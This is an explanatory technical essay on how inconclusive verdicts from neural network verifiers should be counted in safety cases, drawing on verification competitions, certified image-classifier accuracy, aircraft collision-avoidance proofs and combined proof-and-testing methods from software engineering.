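# Inconclusive verification results as evidence in AI safety cases

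## What an unknown verdict says, and why a safety case must decide how to count it

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a given set. Testing cannot do this, because it samples a finite number of points from an effectively infinite input space. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. Given a network and a property, it returns one of three verdicts: the property holds, the network violates it, or the answer is unknown.

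A proof supports an argument that a system is safe, a violation counts against it, and an unknown verdict does neither by itself. Anyone who bases a safety argument on verification results still has to decide how to count the unknown verdicts, and that decision can change which of two networks looks safer.

### The query and its three answers

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give the general form of a verification query. It has a network, which is a function f; a set X of permitted inputs; and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The verifier has to settle whether

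x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

or in words, whether every permitted input produces an acceptable output. "Holds" means that the verifier has a proof of this. "Violated" normally comes with a counterexample, a permitted input whose output falls outside Y, which anyone can check by running the network on it. "Unknown" means that the verifier reached neither conclusion.

Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph as a stop sign. X is the set of all images within a distance ε of that photograph, often measured as the largest change to any single pixel value. Y is the set of outputs in which "stop sign" scores higher than every other label. If the property holds, no change within ε alters the label, even one chosen by an attacker. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, assurance guidance on the University of York's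 website, point out that this guarantee covers only a small region around one input. A statement about a whole classifier therefore rests on thousands of separate queries, one for each test image.

The same form covers properties unrelated to images. The neural network versions of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, are a standard example in this field. Each network takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft and scores five possible turn advisories. A query might limit these numbers to ranges in which an intruder is close and dead ahead, and require that "no turn needed" is never the preferred advisory.

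Engineers write such queries in a shared language, VNN-LIB. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), version 1.0 of the language had no formal semantics, or mathematical definition of what a query means, so nobody could prove that a verifier reading the language was correct. Version 2.0 is meant to fix this. In any language, a verdict applies only to the query as written and cannot show whether that query captures the hazard the engineer had in mind.

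### Soundness, completeness and the reasons a verifier stops

A verifier is sound if it reports that a property holds only when the property does hold. It is complete if it would decide every query given enough time and memory. Definitions of soundness vary slightly. Liu and colleagues apply it only to the verdict "holds", while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. An incomplete verifier can stay sound by returning "unknown" whenever its proof attempt fails. Complete verifiers also return "unknown", because they may need more time or memory than the user has.

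A sound verifier stops without an answer because its bounds are too loose or because it runs out of time, and tightening the bounds takes time. Finding the exact set of outputs that a network can produce over X takes a lot of computation, so many verifiers compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set lies inside Y, the property holds. If it doesn't, either the network violates the property or the approximation is too loose to prove it. Consider a toy network in which two neurons each pass on the input x when it is positive and output zero otherwise, and the network's output is one neuron minus the other plus 0.5. For x between 0 and 1, the output is always exactly 0.5, so it is never negative. But a verifier that bounds each neuron separately uses only the fact that both lie between 0 and 1, so it calculates that the output lies between −0.5 and 1.5, which doesn't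 rule out a negative output. The usual remedy, branch and bound, splits the query into smaller ones and bounds the output again on each. Here, the same calculation gives an output between 0 and 1 both for x between 0 and 0.5 and for x between 0.5 and 1, so one split completes the proof. For real networks, the number of splits can grow exponentially, and the verifier may reach its time limit before it has resolved every smaller query.

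Somebody chooses that limit. In the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), the main public comparison of these tools, it is whoever proposes the queries. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proposer sets the time limits for a set of queries, which can total at most six hours. To fit under that cap, the 186 ACAS Xu queries got 116 seconds each, although the original verification runs took anything from seconds to days and some never finished. An unknown verdict therefore depends on the query, the tool and the time limit together.

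An unknown verdict reveals little about the network itself. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on a large collection of local robustness queries. On 600 queries about image classifiers with tanh neurons, a common type, the only suitable tool that ran on ordinary processors decided none. Tools that ran on graphics processors decided 497 of the 600 and found violations in 494, so most of the queries the first tool left undecided had counterexamples. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses queries built so that the property certainly holds and no counterexample exists, yet verifiers still slowed down or timed out as the bounds on the network's neurons grew looser.

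Like an unknown verdict, a "holds" verdict can be a weak point in a safety argument and needs some support of its own, because "sound" describes an algorithm rather than the program an engineer runs. The same stress-testing project found a bug that had made a popular verifier issue false proofs, and the verifier's developers have since fixed it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers which are sound in theory may also fail to cover every output of the network as deployed, because computers round numbers and different machines round them differently. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks apply inside their neurons. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as its input grows. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but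 an input about three millionths larger gives slightly less.

The competition awards 10 points for a correct verdict, deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and gives zero for an unknown. A guess therefore raises a tool's expected score only if it has a better than 93.75% chance of being right. Scoring an unknown as zero is a sensible way to rank tools, because it discourages guessing on questions they could not settle, but it does not indicate how far to trust a network whose verification ended in an unknown.

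### Three situations that share the label

People use "unknown" for situations that have different remedies. In the simplest one, the verifier runs out of time or memory, or reaches the limits of its bounds, and returns neither a proof nor a counterexample for the property as a whole.

Often, however, the verifier has proved something by the time it stops. Suppose the verifier in the toy example had reached its time limit after the first half. The property would be proven for x between 0 and 0.5, and the interval from 0.5 to 1 would be an unresolved region, a part of the input space with neither a proof nor a counterexample. The verdict on the query would still be "unknown", and a tool that reports only the final verdict would discard the proof for the first half. An engineer who keeps the result for each piece can say where the property is proven and where it is not. This is easiest when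 the verifier splits the input ranges themselves. Some leading verifiers split on the internal state of neurons instead, so the unresolved region is the set of all inputs that put certain neurons into certain states, which is much harder to describe or to recognise in operation.

An inconclusive result can also mean that the tool crashed or does not support the network at all. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose verifiers for C programs on 912 queries about neural network code, all with known answers. One tool, 2LS, returned "unknown" on 894 of them. Judging from its logs, a check stops the analysis when it detects certain mathematical functions. Across all eight tools, almost a third of the inconclusive verdicts arrived within the first seconds, which suggests that the tools stopped without seriously attempting those queries. ESBMC never returned "unknown", but it left 750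 queries undecided and reported all of them as timeouts or lack of memory. CBMC reported some of its timeouts as errors. These are not the specialised verifiers that compete in VNN-COMP, so the proportions do not carry over to the competition, but the difficulty of inferring a cause from a label does. VNN-COMP gives a timeout, a runtime error and an unknown the same score of zero.

This difference has practical consequences for a safety argument. A timeout at least records a serious attempt, and more time or tighter bounds may settle the query. If the tool doesn't support a function, there is no verification result to count until someone runs another tool. An engineer who receives a spreadsheet with "unknown" in 900 rows should ask for the logs before drawing any conclusion about the network.

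### Why the counting matters to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its basic parts are a claim, the evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Developers write safety cases for regulators, customers or their own management, and a reviewer's job is to look for places where the argument does not follow.

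Grese and Pasareanu mention a network that classifies a driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast. A safety case for a car that shares control with its driver could claim that small disturbances in the sensor readings will never make the network mistake a fast driver for a slow one. The evidence would be a set of verification queries around recorded readings, and the argument would be that those readings are representative of driving on the road and that the network passed every query. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 940 of 1,000 queries came back proven and 60 unknown. The developer could no longer argue that the network passed every query. They could weaken the claim, find other evidence for the 60, or argue that the 60 do not matter, but each option needs a reason that a reviewer can inspect.

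Real figures show that the choice is more than bookkeeping. Ladner and colleagues include results for pairs of image classifiers that differ mainly in width, the number of units per layer. All of them went through certified training, a method of training that makes robustness easier to prove. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the verifier α,β-CROWN, which went on to win the 2026 competition, had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images, with pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full range. The smaller network, CNN-7, classified 83.54% of the images correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of images both classified correctly and proven robust, was 66.04%, and 6.58% of the queries timed out. For the wider network the figures were 85.37%, 60.28% and 14.33%. (Timeout rates for the four other networks in the same comparison ran from about 1% to 4%.)

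The left part of the table below restates those results, and the right part is calculated from them. The column that counts timeouts as passes assumes that every image that timed out was correctly classified, which Ladner and colleagues do not state. This is reasonable if each query checks against the true label, because a misclassified image is then its own counterexample and a verifier should find it at once.

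| Network | Correctly classified | Proven robust | Timed out | Score if timeouts are failures | Score if timeouts are passes | Score if timeouts are left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% | 72.62% | 70.69% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% | 74.61% | 70.36% |

The ranking of the two networks differs between the columns only because timeouts are counted differently. The smaller network is better by almost six percentage points if a timeout counts as a failure, but the wider one is better by two points if it counts as a pass.

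Leaving out the timeouts is also an established practice. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses verification to find the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, gives each query 45 seconds of branch and bound and reports robustness only for the cases the verifier decided. About 1% to 5% of the cases in its main experiments timed out, and a share near the lower end would hardly affect a comparison. With 14% undecided, as here, the practice is harder to defend, because it means assuming that the undecided queries would have come out like the decided ones, although they are the ones the verifier had most trouble with. That assumption makes the two networks look practically equal.

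If the verifier is sound and the assumption about misclassified images holds, the passes and failures columns give lower and upper bounds on robustness. The smaller network is robust on between 66.04% and 72.62% of the images, and the wider one on between 60.28% and 74.61%. The second range contains the first, so the verification results alone cannot rank the two. If the same fraction of timeouts is robust in both networks, the wider one is more robust only if that fraction exceeds about 74% (5.76 divided by 7.75). Someone choosing between them for a safety-critical use needs either a reason to believe the fraction is that high or a rule for deciding without one.

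Engineers and researchers have several rules for counting unknown verdicts. The strictest is to count every one as a failure. Another is to search for counterexamples in whatever the verifier left undecided, and to treat a thorough search that finds none as evidence. A developer can also accept the gap and cover it during operation with a monitor that triggers a safe response when an input falls outside the proven regions. Where a partial proof exists, engineers can calculate how often inputs in real use would land in the unresolved region and take that as an upper bound on the probability of failure. An assessor can also treat an undecided property as an uncertain statement and adjust confidence in it according to how similar undecided properties have turned out.

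## The case for counting unknown verdicts as failures

The strictest rule lets a safety case rely only on properties that a verifier has proven. It treats an unknown verdict the same as a violation, even though some of the unresolved properties probably hold.

The main argument for counting unknown verdicts as failures is that the burden of proof is on the developer. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that a safety-critical system in aviation needs evidence that it meets its requirements. One such requirement is that a catastrophic failure has a probability below one in a billion per hour of flight. An unknown verdict does not provide that evidence, so the developer should get no credit for it. The developer is also best placed to resolve the verdict, by paying for more computing time, finding a better tool or changing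 the network.

With a sound verifier, the rule also produces a score that can understate the network's quality but never overstate it. Let P be the share of queries that the verifier proves, V the share for which it finds counterexamples, and U the share it leaves unknown, so that P + V + U = 1. The rule reports P, and P and P + U are the same lower and upper bounds as in the earlier comparison of two image classifiers. More computing time can raise P by resolving unknown queries, but it cannot undo a sound proof.

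Finally, when unknown verdicts count as failures, a developer gains nothing by using a weak verifier. Suppose 700 of 1,000 properties hold, and a weak verifier proves 400 and finds counterexamples to 50. Counting the other 550 as passes gives a score of 95%, and leaving them out gives 89%, both well above the true 70%. Counting them as failures gives 40%. A verifier that settled every property would give 70% under all three methods. Switching to it would therefore raise the developer's score by 30 points if unknowns count as failures, but would lower it under the other two methods.

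Even when unknown verdicts count as failures, a developer can raise the score by using a tool that issues false proofs or by asking easier questions, for example about smaller disturbances to each image. An assessor has to check for both separately.

### Certified accuracy

Researchers who train image classifiers to resist small disturbances already count unknown verdicts as failures when they report certified accuracy. An image lowers the figure equally whether the classifier mislabels it, the verifier finds a counterexample or the verifier times out. The figure is therefore a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy under those disturbances for the images tested. Extending it to images in general requires statistical inference and an argument that the test set resembles the images the system will process.

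The same idea works for regions of input space. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained 50 small networks to replace a large lookup table from an early prototype of ACAS sXu, a relative of ACAS Xu for small drones. They grouped the table's entries into boxes within which the correct advisory is always the same, and used a verifier to check whether the network gives that advisory throughout each box. Where the verifier found a counterexample, they split the box into four and checked each piece. If a piece with a counterexample was already down to 5% of the full range in every dimension, they counted the whole piece against the network, even if the advisory was wrong in only one corner. They ran this procedure on about 1% of the boxes for 45 of the networks. The median network was robust on 99.66% of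 the volume and the worst on 67.03%.

Their run also shows that a strict score can depend on how much computing time the verifier gets. With four processor threads and a 20-minute limit, the verifier finished 36,277 of the 36,375 boxes. Another 95 needed eight threads and a two-hour limit, and the last three finished within 45 minutes on 96 threads. If the team had stopped at the first limit and applied the strict rule, 98 boxes would have counted against the networks only because the verifier ran out of time.

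### How caution spreads through a closed-loop analysis

A robust advisory in one situation does not show that two aircraft will stay apart, because each advisory changes the situation in which the network gives the next one. A closed-loop analysis follows the network and the aircraft together over time. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, set out a general way to do this. They applied it to collision avoidance in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), using two open-source systems modelled on early versions of the ACAS X family. VerticalCAS tells the pilot to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS, which resembles ACAS Xu, gives turn advisories. The analysis of VerticalCAS runs as follows:

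1. Divide the possible situations into cells. There are 653,600 of them, each covering a narrow range of relative altitude, of the aircraft's own vertical speed, and of the time left until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation.
2. For each cell and each advisory, ask a verifier whether the network could give that advisory anywhere in the cell. Strike an advisory off the cell's list only if the verifier proves that the network never gives it there.
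3. Assume that the network can give any advisory still on the list from any point in the cell, and calculate every situation that could follow one second later.
4. Mark every cell that overlaps with those situations as reachable in full, and repeat the calculation from the reachable cells.

The analysis ends when it reaches a cell containing a near midair collision (less than 500 feet of horizontal and 100 feet of vertical separation) or when the set of reachable cells stops changing. If the set stops changing and includes no such cell, the system is safe under the assumed flight dynamics.

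In this experiment the verifier, ReluVal, settled all 52.5 million queries in 5.54 hours of processor time. The caution therefore came from treating each cell as a whole, not from timeouts. But the method could handle an unknown verdict in the same way, by keeping the advisory on the list. Any proof that still succeeded would be valid.

The VerticalCAS equations show how treating an unresolved advisory as possible enlarges the reachable set. In this example, whose cell sizes are invented, one cell covers a level-flying intruder 200 to 210 feet above an aircraft that is climbing at 0 to 2 feet per second. If the network always advises a descent here, at an acceleration of 12.2 feet per second squared, the intruder will be between 204.1 and 216.1 feet above the aircraft one second later. With cells 10 feet tall, the analysis marks everything from 200 to 220 feet as reachable. If the verifier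 could not rule out a climb advisory, the analysis must also include the range from 191.9 to 203.9 feet, which adds the cell from 190 to 200 feet. The next step then has to include every advisory possible in that cell, including some for situations that the real aircraft would never enter. Over many steps, a few unresolved queries can make the reachable set include a collision that could not happen.

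Even so, Julian and Kochenderfer proved that if the pilot accelerates exactly as modelled, the aircraft are at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation. The reachable set settles 29 seconds later and contains no collision. The proof still holds if the accelerations vary by up to 5 feet per second squared, although the guaranteed vertical separation at that moment falls to 101 feet. At 6 feet per second squared, it falls to 12 feet and the proof fails. For HorizontalCAS, they used 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion queries to prove a separation of 1,046 feet, more than twice the required distance.

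These guarantees hold only if every step of the analysis is sound. Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu for checking only separate instants, since the aircraft might come too close in between. The same criticism applies to Julian and Kochenderfer, who check once a second. In HorizontalCAS, the aircraft fly at 200 and 185 feet per second, so the distance between them can dip by at most about 193 feet between two checks, which still leaves more than 850 feet. The vertical result has a much smaller margin, because 101 feet is only one foot above the limit.

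The general paper also compares ways of listing the possible actions, using a textbook problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. Testing 100 random points in each of 341,523 cells found 344,126 possible actions. ReluVal found one more. A second verifier, Reluplex, added three spurious ones, which the network gives only just outside the cells in question. An action should stay on the list until a verifier has excluded it, because a missing action can make a proof false, while spurious actions at worst make it harder to complete.

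### Why competitions score an unknown differently

SV-COMP, the corresponding competition for ordinary software, scores verdicts on the same principle as VNN-COMP but with different numbers. Beyer and Strejček, in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, give its scores:

| Verdict | VNN-COMP 2026 | SV-COMP 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proof | 10 | 2 |
| Correct violation | 10 | 1 |
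| Unknown | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong proof | −150 | −32 |
| False alarm | −150 | −16 |

In SV-COMP, a wrong proof loses twice as many points as a false alarm, but a correct proof also gains twice as many as a correctly reported violation. Guessing either result therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has a better than 94.1% chance of being right (32/34 for a proof, 16/17 for a violation). This threshold is close to the one in VNN-COMP.

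Both competitions score an unknown between a right answer and a wrong one to discourage guessing, whereas certified accuracy counts it the same as a counterexample. These rules don't conflict, because the competitions rank tools and certified accuracy measures what has been shown about a network. VNN-COMP also scales the scores on each set of queries so that the best tool gets 100. A tool that settled only five queries out of a hundred would score 100 if no rival did better, so that score doesn't show that the networks have the properties being checked.

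A safety case also needs the opposite burden of proof from a verification competition. When two tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues place the burden on the tool that claims a violation and accept the claim only if it comes with a valid counterexample. This is practical for a competition because a counterexample is easy to check. A safety case that borrowed the convention would presume an undecided network safe until somebody found a counterexample.

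### Objections and replies

Critics of the strict rule can say that it loses information by combining counterexamples and timeouts in a single figure. An engineer who has a counterexample knows that the network needs fixing, while one who has a timeout may only need a longer run. In the comparison of the two image classifiers, if the timeouts were all on correctly classified images, the verifier found counterexamples on about 11% of the images for each network, so the wider network's lower certified accuracy came entirely from its timeouts.

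The reply is to publish P, V and U separately and let only P support the safety claim. This works well when a case has to meet a fixed threshold, because a lower bound above the threshold is enough. It helps less in choosing between two networks, because the less robust network may have the higher lower bound.

Another complaint is that the rule counts a verifier's limits against the network. Irfan and colleagues' closed-loop analysis shows how this can happen. It was inconclusive with 6.86 million cells, but with 34.6 million it proved that the same networks keep the aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart, provided that the intruder does not turn and the other aircraft follows each turn advisory exactly. Someone who had counted the first result as a failure would have been wrong about the networks, but correcting the mistake would only have raised the verifier's average running time per network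 from about three hours to four.

Some queries take much more computing to settle. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed for position errors of up to 5% in HorizontalCAS, ReluVal needed about a hundred times as long, and they still could not prove safety. If no practical amount of computing will settle most queries, counting unknowns as failures gives every candidate a score near zero and stops being informative.

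The rule can also be unfair if people apply it only to the new system. Irfan and colleagues ran the same analysis on the lookup table that their networks were meant to replace. When they let turn rates vary by 0.1 degrees per second, they could guarantee 818.9 feet of separation for the networks but only 410 for the table, less than the 500 required. If an authority applied the rule to the networks but exempted the table because it was familiar, it could keep the system with the weaker guarantee.

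A related difficulty is deciding whether to apply the rule to local properties of the network or to the whole system. Julian (2020), in *Safe and efficient aircraft guidance and control using neural networks*, points out that a network may give an unsafe advisory in some situation and still be safe overall, if its own earlier advisories keep the aircraft out of that situation. Irfan and colleagues found that every network they tested had counterexamples to local robustness, but the closed loop was provably free of collisions under their assumptions. Local failures should count against a claim that the network is locally robust, but whether they also count against a claim that the aircraft is safe depends on the argument connecting the two claims.

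The most practically important objection is that developers will design for the score. Certified training, which makes networks easier to verify, optimises a calculated bound on the network's worst behaviour around each training image. Because the bound is loose, training also penalises the network for outputs it would never produce, which usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. Conventional classifiers have exceeded 95% on CIFAR-10 for years, while the two certified networks in the earlier comparison reached about 84% and 85%. Differences in architecture probably explain part of that gap. A developer who chose between the two certified networks by certified accuracy would pick the one that misclassifies 183 more of the 10,000 undisturbed test images.

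Collision avoidance involves a similar trade-off. The safety proof for HorizontalCAS failed when Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the turn rates to vary even slightly. They then retrained the networks with a lower penalty for alerting and could prove safety with variations of up to 0.2 degrees per second. But the retrained system alerts more often, and pilots have to respond to each alert.

But trying to obtain a proof sometimes improves the system. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed VerticalCAS pilots a three-second delay in responding, many collisions became reachable because of a weakness in the design. If a pilot still following an old advisory passed the intruder's altitude, the network could reverse its advice more than once. Preventing repeated reversals removed every reachable collision. Whether a stronger proof is worth a loss of ordinary accuracy depends on the hazard. It makes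 more sense to accept the loss when an attacker can choose the worst disturbance than when the main risk is everyday misclassification. In either case, a developer can limit the loss by setting a minimum for ordinary accuracy before looking at the certified figure.

### Withholding credit is not finding a violation

Counting unknown verdicts as failures is defensible as a way to bound the failure rate, but not as a claim that those properties actually fail. If a verifier proves 900 of 1,000 properties, finds counterexamples to 40 and leaves 60 unknown, a developer can correctly report that at least 90% of the properties hold and at most 10% fail. The developer cannot report that 10% fail, because the verifier has not shown that the 60 unknown properties do. In a competition, a tool that reported those 60 as violations would risk a penalty on each one.

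Research papers can blur the difference between failing to prove a system safe and proving it unsafe. Julian and Kochenderfer's algorithm returns "Unsafe" whenever a collision cell becomes reachable, and their results for VerticalCAS record "No" under "Safe" for the widest range of accelerations. They explain that over-approximation may have caused this result, so the method cannot prove that the real system is unsafe. "Not proven safe" would be a better label. Proving danger requires an actual sequence of events that ends in a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) makes this stronger claim about an early set of networks for ACAS Xu itself, and gives the network's advisory and the aircraft's relative position at each step of an encounter.

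An upper bound on failures is useful as a condition for approval because it errs on the safe side. AI developers reason the same way when they cannot rule out a dangerous capability and so treat the model as having it. But the same bound can be far too high as an estimate of how many accidents to expect. A company that used it to divide its safety budget might spend most of the money on the part of the system that is hardest to verify instead of the part most likely to fail.

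## The case for covering the gap with targeted testing

A partial proof identifies the inputs that the verifier left undecided, so a developer can test those inputs directly. Where the verifier has a proof, a test can at most expose a mistake in that proof or a difference between the verified network and the deployed one. In the unresolved region a test can expose a violation, so advocates of targeted testing put most of the effort there. Ordinary testing does not focus on this region, so if it contains 2% of the inputs that a system meets in use, only about 60 of 3,000 tests taken from normal use will fall in it.

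### What a software prover hands to the tester

Engineers worked out this approach for conventional software, where verifiers also run out of time. One common type, the model checker, searches all the states a program can reach. Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Model Checking*, point out that a model checker that stops without a conclusive result normally discards everything it has established. They propose that it always return a condition describing the states it has verified, so that another tool can check the rest.

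One of their examples is a short program with two branches. One branch counts up to a million in a loop, then checks that the counter is at least a million. The other multiplies 5 by 6 and checks that the product is at least 5. Predicate analysis, which tracks general relations between variables, proves the loop correct, but their version cannot handle multiplication. Explicit-value analysis, which tracks exact numbers, computes 30 immediately but might have to step through the loop a million times. Neither can prove the whole program alone. If predicate analysis passes on a condition that marks only the multiplication branch as unverified, explicit-value analysis can complete the proof by checking that 30 is at least 5.

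Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2011) measured the benefit on 24 programs in an earlier technical report, also called *Conditional Model Checking*. Explicit-value analysis returned "unknown" on all 24. Predicate analysis settled three and timed out after 15 minutes on the rest. Running one after the other without passing on any information also settled only three. When predicate analysis received the condition from explicit-value analysis, the pair settled 22, and total processor time fell from about 19,000 seconds to 3,600. Of those 22 programs, eight contained a known bug and 14 were correct, so explicit-value analysis had returned "unknown" for both faulty and correct programs.

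A testing tool can also receive the condition. In *Just Test What You Cannot Verify!* (2015), Czech, Jakobs and Wehrheim turn the condition into a residual program, an ordinary program that contains only the unverified executions, so standard testing tools can run it. They prove that the original program is safe exactly when the residual program is safe. So if the verifier is sound, a tester misses no bugs by skipping the verified executions. The residual program can be longer than the original, because the verifier may have unrolled a loop before it stopped. Another version of their method avoids this by deleting only the statements that cannot affect an unproven check.

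Many practical tools also rely on assumptions they never check, such as that adding two numbers never exceeds the largest value the computer can store. *Guiding Dynamic Symbolic Execution toward Unverified Program Executions* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, 2016) describes a way to pass these assumptions to the testing tool along with the proofs. In its example, a banking method adds a deposit to a balance and then checks that the balance has not shrunk. The analyser Clousot proves that this check succeeds, assuming the addition does not overflow. Only tests in which it does overflow are therefore worth running, and instructions added to the program abort the others early.

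The tests came from Pex, a tool that runs a program, records the condition at each branch and solves for inputs that would take a different path. On 101 methods written in C#, steering Pex in this way cut the number of tests from 637 to 535. The number that reached unverified executions rose from 336 to 360, and the number that failed rose from 145 to 150. A failing test did not always indicate a bug, because Pex ran each method in isolation, with inputs that the rest of the program might never supply. On the 72 methods where every set-up produced the same number of useful tests, testing time fell by 110 seconds, from 210 to 100. These times exclude Clousot's running time, which averaged 1.9 seconds per method, or roughly 137 seconds for 72 methods. The technique therefore saves time overall only if the developer would have run the analyser anyway, as Christakis and colleagues assume.

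SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language for high-integrity software, divides the work between proof and testing by subprogram instead of by execution. Each subprogram can have a contract, which consists of a precondition that its callers must meet and a postcondition that it guarantees when it returns. The prover, GNATprove, checks each subprogram separately and assumes that any others it calls respect their contracts. If a team tests some of the called subprograms instead of proving them, the tester checks this assumption by running the program with the contracts enabled as run-time checks and looking for violations.

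*Combining Formal Verification and Testing*, from GNATprove's developer AdaCore, sets the goal that combining the two should give as much confidence as testing alone. That goal is suitably modest, because when a proof relies on a tested contract, its conclusion can be false if the tests missed a breach. According to AdaCore's training course *Test and Proof*, Altran UK has used one such combination on several projects. It proves that each unit is free of run-time errors and uses integration tests to check the contracts that those proofs assume. The course also describes running the integration tests twice, once with the contract checks on and once with them off, to confirm that the final executable behaves the same way.

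### What engineers do with a check that stays unproved

Testing is one of several responses to an unproved check in software. NVIDIA's *Unit Implementation*, guidance for developers who use GNATprove, begins with allowing the prover more steps and adding intermediate facts to help it, such as statements that stay true on every pass through a loop. Developers may also strengthen a subprogram's precondition, provided all its callers will still satisfy it, or weaken its postcondition, provided the result is still enough for all callers. Without these restrictions, a developer could make a proof succeed by moving the problem to another part of the program.

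A team can also suppress a message or justify it. AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* advises identifying the type of message first, because the prover raises false alarms and some unproved checks need only a better contract or different settings. A justification is a person's argument that the check cannot fail, so its reliability depends on how well it is reviewed. NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* applies similar discipline to the prover's own assumptions, linking each part of each assumption to the development step that ensures it and explaining why that step is sufficient.

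These reviews depend on an engineer being able to read the line of code that the unproved check belongs to. An unresolved region of a neural network's inputs is described only by numerical ranges or neuron states, and a reviewer can rarely use these to argue that the property holds. A safety case for a neural network therefore has to rely more on searching for counterexamples.

### Searching the undecided parts of a neural network query

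When branch and bound runs out of time, it leaves a list of undecided subproblems. In the stop-sign example, the margin is the stop sign's score minus the highest score of any other label, and the property holds as long as the margin stays above zero. For each subproblem the verifier has calculated a lower bound on the margin. A bound above zero would be a proof, so every undecided subproblem has a bound of zero or less. A targeted search can then proceed as follows:

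1. Export each undecided subproblem with its lower bound and its limits on inputs or neuron states.
2. Run the network on the input that the bounding calculation identifies as the worst. If the true margin there is negative, the input is a counterexample and the search is over.
3. Rank the remaining subproblems by how close they seem to a violation.
4. Attack them in that order. A gradient attack starts from one input, works out which small change lowers the margin fastest, takes a step in that direction, moves back into the permitted range if it has left it, and repeats. Random sampling can cover places that the attack never visits.
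5. Report any counterexample. If there is none, return the inputs with the lowest margins to the verifier, which can split the subproblems around them and calculate tighter bounds.

The ranking should use the true margin as well as the lower bound, as this example with invented numbers shows:

| Subproblem | Lower bound on margin | True margin at the worst input | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
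| A | −0.02 | 0.30 | Split again, since a slightly tighter bound would prove it |
| B | −1.50 | 1.10 | Split again, since most of the gap may be looseness |
| C | −0.60 | 0.05 | Attack first, since the margin has only 0.05 left to fall |

A ranking by lower bound alone would send the attack to B, where the network may be perfectly safe and the verifier merely imprecise.

If the verifier splits on neuron states, an attack can easily leave the subproblem where it started. This doesn't matter when the aim is to refute the property, because any permitted input with a negative margin is a counterexample to the whole query.

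Most verifiers already include part of this search. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes a typical arrangement, in which the verifier runs a 40-step gradient attack before branch and bound and, during branch and bound, runs the network on the inputs that give the lower bounds. Ladner and colleagues describe several variations in the 2026 competition. NNV runs a fixed number of simulations before it attempts a proof, while Agate runs an attack and a proof in parallel. CORA repeatedly narrows the set of inputs that could still be unsafe. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that finished ninth of 13, runs one gradient attack, then attempts a proof without any splitting, and returns "unknown" if neither succeeds.

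Before planning more tests, an engineer should find out what the verifier has already tried. If the verifier ran a 40-step attack on the query, repeating that attack from the same starting point adds nothing. The new tests have to use different starting points, a different method or much more time.

In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (2022), Huan Zhang and colleagues used branch and bound itself as the attack, searching over which neurons are on or off instead of moving directly through the input space. More recent work, including *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) and *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025), focuses on how the verifier moves through the subproblems. ACT, an entrant in the 2026 competition, uses several of these ideas,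 including early attacks on subproblems and a tree search like those in game-playing programs. It came tenth but entered only 14 of the 30 sets of queries, so its rank is weak evidence about the value of this kind of search.

Any counterexample must be checked on the deployed network before it counts. The competition's organisers reran each one in a fixed software environment and required its input to meet the specification exactly. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. Agate lost points because a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it reported. Running the tests on the real hardware also captures the rounding errors that a proof in exact arithmetic leaves out.

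### What a run without failures supports

A valid counterexample settles a query. A search that finds none supports a numerical claim only if the tests were a suitable random sample.

Let p be the probability that the network violates the property on an input that it meets in use and that falls in the unresolved region. If an engineer draws n such inputs independently, the probability that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the engineer rejects every value of p for which this result would have had less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives satisfies

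(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

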